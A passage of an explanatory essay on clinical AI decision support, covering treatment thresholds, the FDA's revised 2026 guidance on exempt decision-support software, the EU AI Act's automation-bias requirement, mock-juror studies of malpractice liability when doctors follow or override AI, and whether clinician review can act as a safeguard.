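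Hummel separates defining a medical problem from solving it. Whether a score predicts addiction accurately is a factual question, but the choice between aiming for fewer opioid prescriptions and aiming for less pain is largely a question of values. A clinic that adopts the score may start to aim for fewer prescriptions without anyone having chosen that goal.

People can also agree on a prediction and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are trying to be safe. If a doctor considers a missed infection k times as bad as unnecessary treatment, she should treat when the risk exceeds

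1 / (1 + k)

If the baby's risk is 20%, a doctor who sets k at 9 treats, because her threshold is 10%, while a doctor who sets k at 3 waits, because her threshold is 25%. A more accurate algorithm might change the 20% estimate, but the doctors could not use it to determine which value of k is right.

The dispute over opaque systems is partly factual too. Suppose an opaque system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and one with readable reasoning makes 70. If clinicians catch 5 of the opaque system's errors and 30 of the other's, the readable system leaves fewer uncorrected errors, 40 compared with 45. A trial could test whether this happens and also count the right answers that clinicians wrongly changed. If the opaque system led to fewer errors overall, some people would still prefer the readable one, because they think a patient is entitled to reasons that she and her doctor can question. They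 and supporters of the reliability view would then disagree only about how many extra errors that entitlement justifies.

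## What law and liability expect clinicians to check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to question the reasons for a software recommendation helps determine whether the software legally counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can require evidence that they are safe and effective before they go on sale. Congress exempted some decision support software from this regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

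### The independent review test

Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt. The table applies them to an answer with citations about the anticoagulant dose for the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, and to a cancer score from an image classifier whose workings nobody can interpret.

| Condition | Cited answer from a language model | Score from an opaque image classifier |
|---|---|---|
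| It is not intended to process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor | Met if the doctor types in the diagnosis, but not if the tool reads the heart tracing itself | Not met |
| It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as records, studies and guidelines | Met if the sources are sound | Not met |
| It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional | Met by a list of options; a single recommendation needs the FDA's leniency | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
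| It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Depends on what the tool shows her | Makes no difference, since the score has already failed |

The classifier analyses an image, so it would be a device even if its makers could explain every score. Opacity matters for software that works only from text. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a woman's record, including the report of her last mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but the doctor cannot see which facts it used, which of them mattered most, or whether the training patients resembled this woman. The program therefore fails the fourth condition and is a device.

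The FDA's closest examples to a cited answer are two programs that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs is exempt. It supplies the full study reports, explains how it selected them, summarises the strength of each, and identifies the ones that best match the patient. The program for depression treatments is a device because it does not supply the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings on the drug labels. By this standard, an answer might fall short if its links open only abstracts, or if it cites ARISTOTLE without mentioning that few participants had kidneys as weak as this woman's. But the guidance is not binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible.

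The FDA also recommends that software identify the patient information it relies on and flag missing or unexpected values. If a tool printed "weight 64 kg" beside the full dose, the woman's doctor could check that weight against the scales and notice the error.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they actually do with it. A product could meet it even if users seldom opened the sources, as happened with the physicians in Verma and colleagues' experiment. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch.

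Exempt software can also use the output of regulated software. The FDA counts a radiologist's written report as medical information, along with a summary of the marks that approved detection software makes on a scan. A language model that turns such a summary into advice could be exempt, although the clinician reading that advice is one step further from the scan than the radiologist was.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

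The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review, and reissued it on 29 January. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) highlights the new examples of such software, including a program that recommends a particular antibiotic.

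The woman's apixaban dose would probably qualify, because the drug label supports only the half dose, but Dr Parker's patient would not, because guidelines allow either treatment or monitoring. In practice, the developer makes this judgement first and has a commercial reason to find only one option appropriate. The old preference for lists may not have been safer. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses more often when GPT-4 gave them five possible diagnoses than when it gave them one.

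In the other main change, the FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A sepsis alarm is still a device, but the stated reason is now that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis. Similarly, the FDA would leave alone a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from routine measurements, but not one that predicts them for the next 24 hours.

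The FDA thus accepts that a right to check is of little use to clinicians who don't have time to do it. In its examples of non-urgent decisions, however, it assumes that the clinician has enough time and training. A family doctor choosing an anticoagulant may have only two minutes before her next patient, even though the choice is not urgent.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under Article 14, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or stop the system. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the only cognitive bias the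 Act names.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their 20 hours of training. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the requirement will be hard to enforce and that it focuses on providers without adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. An inspector who finds the warning in the manual still has no easy way to confirm that a tired radiologist remembers it.

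Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. The amendments removed AI in machinery from the high-risk rules but kept AI in medical devices under them, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes.

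The AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to AI medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would exempt them but let the Commission adopt specific rules for them later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). National governments must also agree. In the talks on the Omnibus, they successfully insisted on keeping devices under both the Act and device law, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, which expressed some regret at the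 outcome.

### What mock jurors make of disagreement

Courts, not the FDA's test or Article 14, decide who pays when a patient is harmed. They have dealt with few cases involving AI, so researchers have studied mock jurors instead.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults, aged 18 to 89 and with English as their primary language, to consider lawsuits against a radiologist who had misread a CT scan (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

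When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality the AI correctly found could also be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

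The jurors had some reason for their view, since dismissing a correct warning is some evidence of carelessness. But a jury hears only about the disagreements that ended badly. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, ten of which show a bleed, and flags nine of the bleeds along with 50 healthy scans. A radiologist correctly dismisses all 50 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one bleed. She was right in 50 of her 51 disagreements with the AI, but only the bleed she dismissed could come before a jury.

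Telling jurors that 50 of the AI's 59 flags (85%) were false would help them understand why a careful radiologist might dismiss one. In the experiment, fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate.

Two earlier studies looked at treatment instead of detection. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues,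 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2023 and 2024 that added German laypeople and physicians. The physicians were included because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by judges.

| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
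| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The later paper prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

All four groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. The top and bottom rows are closer to Bernstein's experiment, because the patient gets the standard dose in both and only the AI's recommendation differs. US adults in 2020 rated that treatment 1.22 points lower when the AI had recommended something else. The gap was 0.42 points among US adults in 2023, 0.30 among German adults and 0.24 among German physicians, though the physicians' result could be due to chance. These gaps are in the same direction as Bernstein's finding, but the later ones are small.

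Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent. Their generous definition of equivalence allows a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among US adults. That is more than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice in the same group. In 2020, US adults rated accepting the nonstandard dose slightly higher than rejecting it, by 0.54 points.

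The participants in these studies reacted to short scenarios and did not hear opposing experts, as a real jury would. Both chemotherapy experiments used the same scenario, and the German physicians worked at academic hospitals, so they may not resemble the experts courts appoint. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

### The incentive to agree

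Tobia and colleagues present their result as good news, since legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would deter doctors from using AI. The same result is troubling for anyone worried about automation bias, because the two decisions that participants in 2020 found most reasonable were those in which the physician followed AI advice that was wrong for the patient.

A doctor's overall risk of liability also depends on how likely she is to harm the patient in the first place, as both papers acknowledge:

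risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

In an invented example, suppose jurors would find against a doctor after a patient is harmed half the time if she followed the AI and three quarters of the time if she overrode it. Overriding then lowers her legal risk only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than a third. A doctor who is sure the AI is wrong should still override it, for her own sake as well as the patient's. But a doctor with only a mild doubt has a legal reason to ignore that doubt, even though the FDA's exemption depends on her relying primarily on her own judgement.

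A doctor can also order another test. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and his colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, if the doctor has time to do it.

### Whether the clinician can be the safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI is right.

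Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. They object that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it assumes clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably detect and correct the errors of complex systems. The experiments on wrong advice support the objection, since clinicians often missed errors even in quiet conditions. They show that a hospital should not treat review as the final safeguard, though not that review is useless.

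In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework developed with help from the Digital Medicine Society. It lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgement and stewardship of technology. Under the framework, physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence, balancing risks and fitting decisions to the patient. According to the AMA, patients will continue to rely on physicians for accountability that "technology alone cannot" provide.

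The framework is an incomplete reply to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. A physician can be accountable for an error she had no realistic chance of catching, and the framework does not specify how much time or what tools she needs to catch it. It does call for training that preserves independent expertise and for trustworthy products from developers. It also says physicians should help decide where human oversight is essential, which implies that oversight may not be essential everywhere. In June 2026, the AMA had separately backed standards for attributing evidence and explaining recommendations in decision support, which would make some checks easier.

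In November the AMA called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, Bettelheim reports. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. These changes would correct an imbalance that researchers at Johns Hopkins University have described, in which people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators.

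If such a liability shield covered only harm that an AI product caused, it would protect a doctor who accepted wrong advice but not one who rejected correct advice, which would give doctors another reason to agree with the AI. If the law also protected the endocrinologist who examined the nodule, recorded why she thought it was a cyst and arranged a follow-up scan, she would be freer to use her own judgement.
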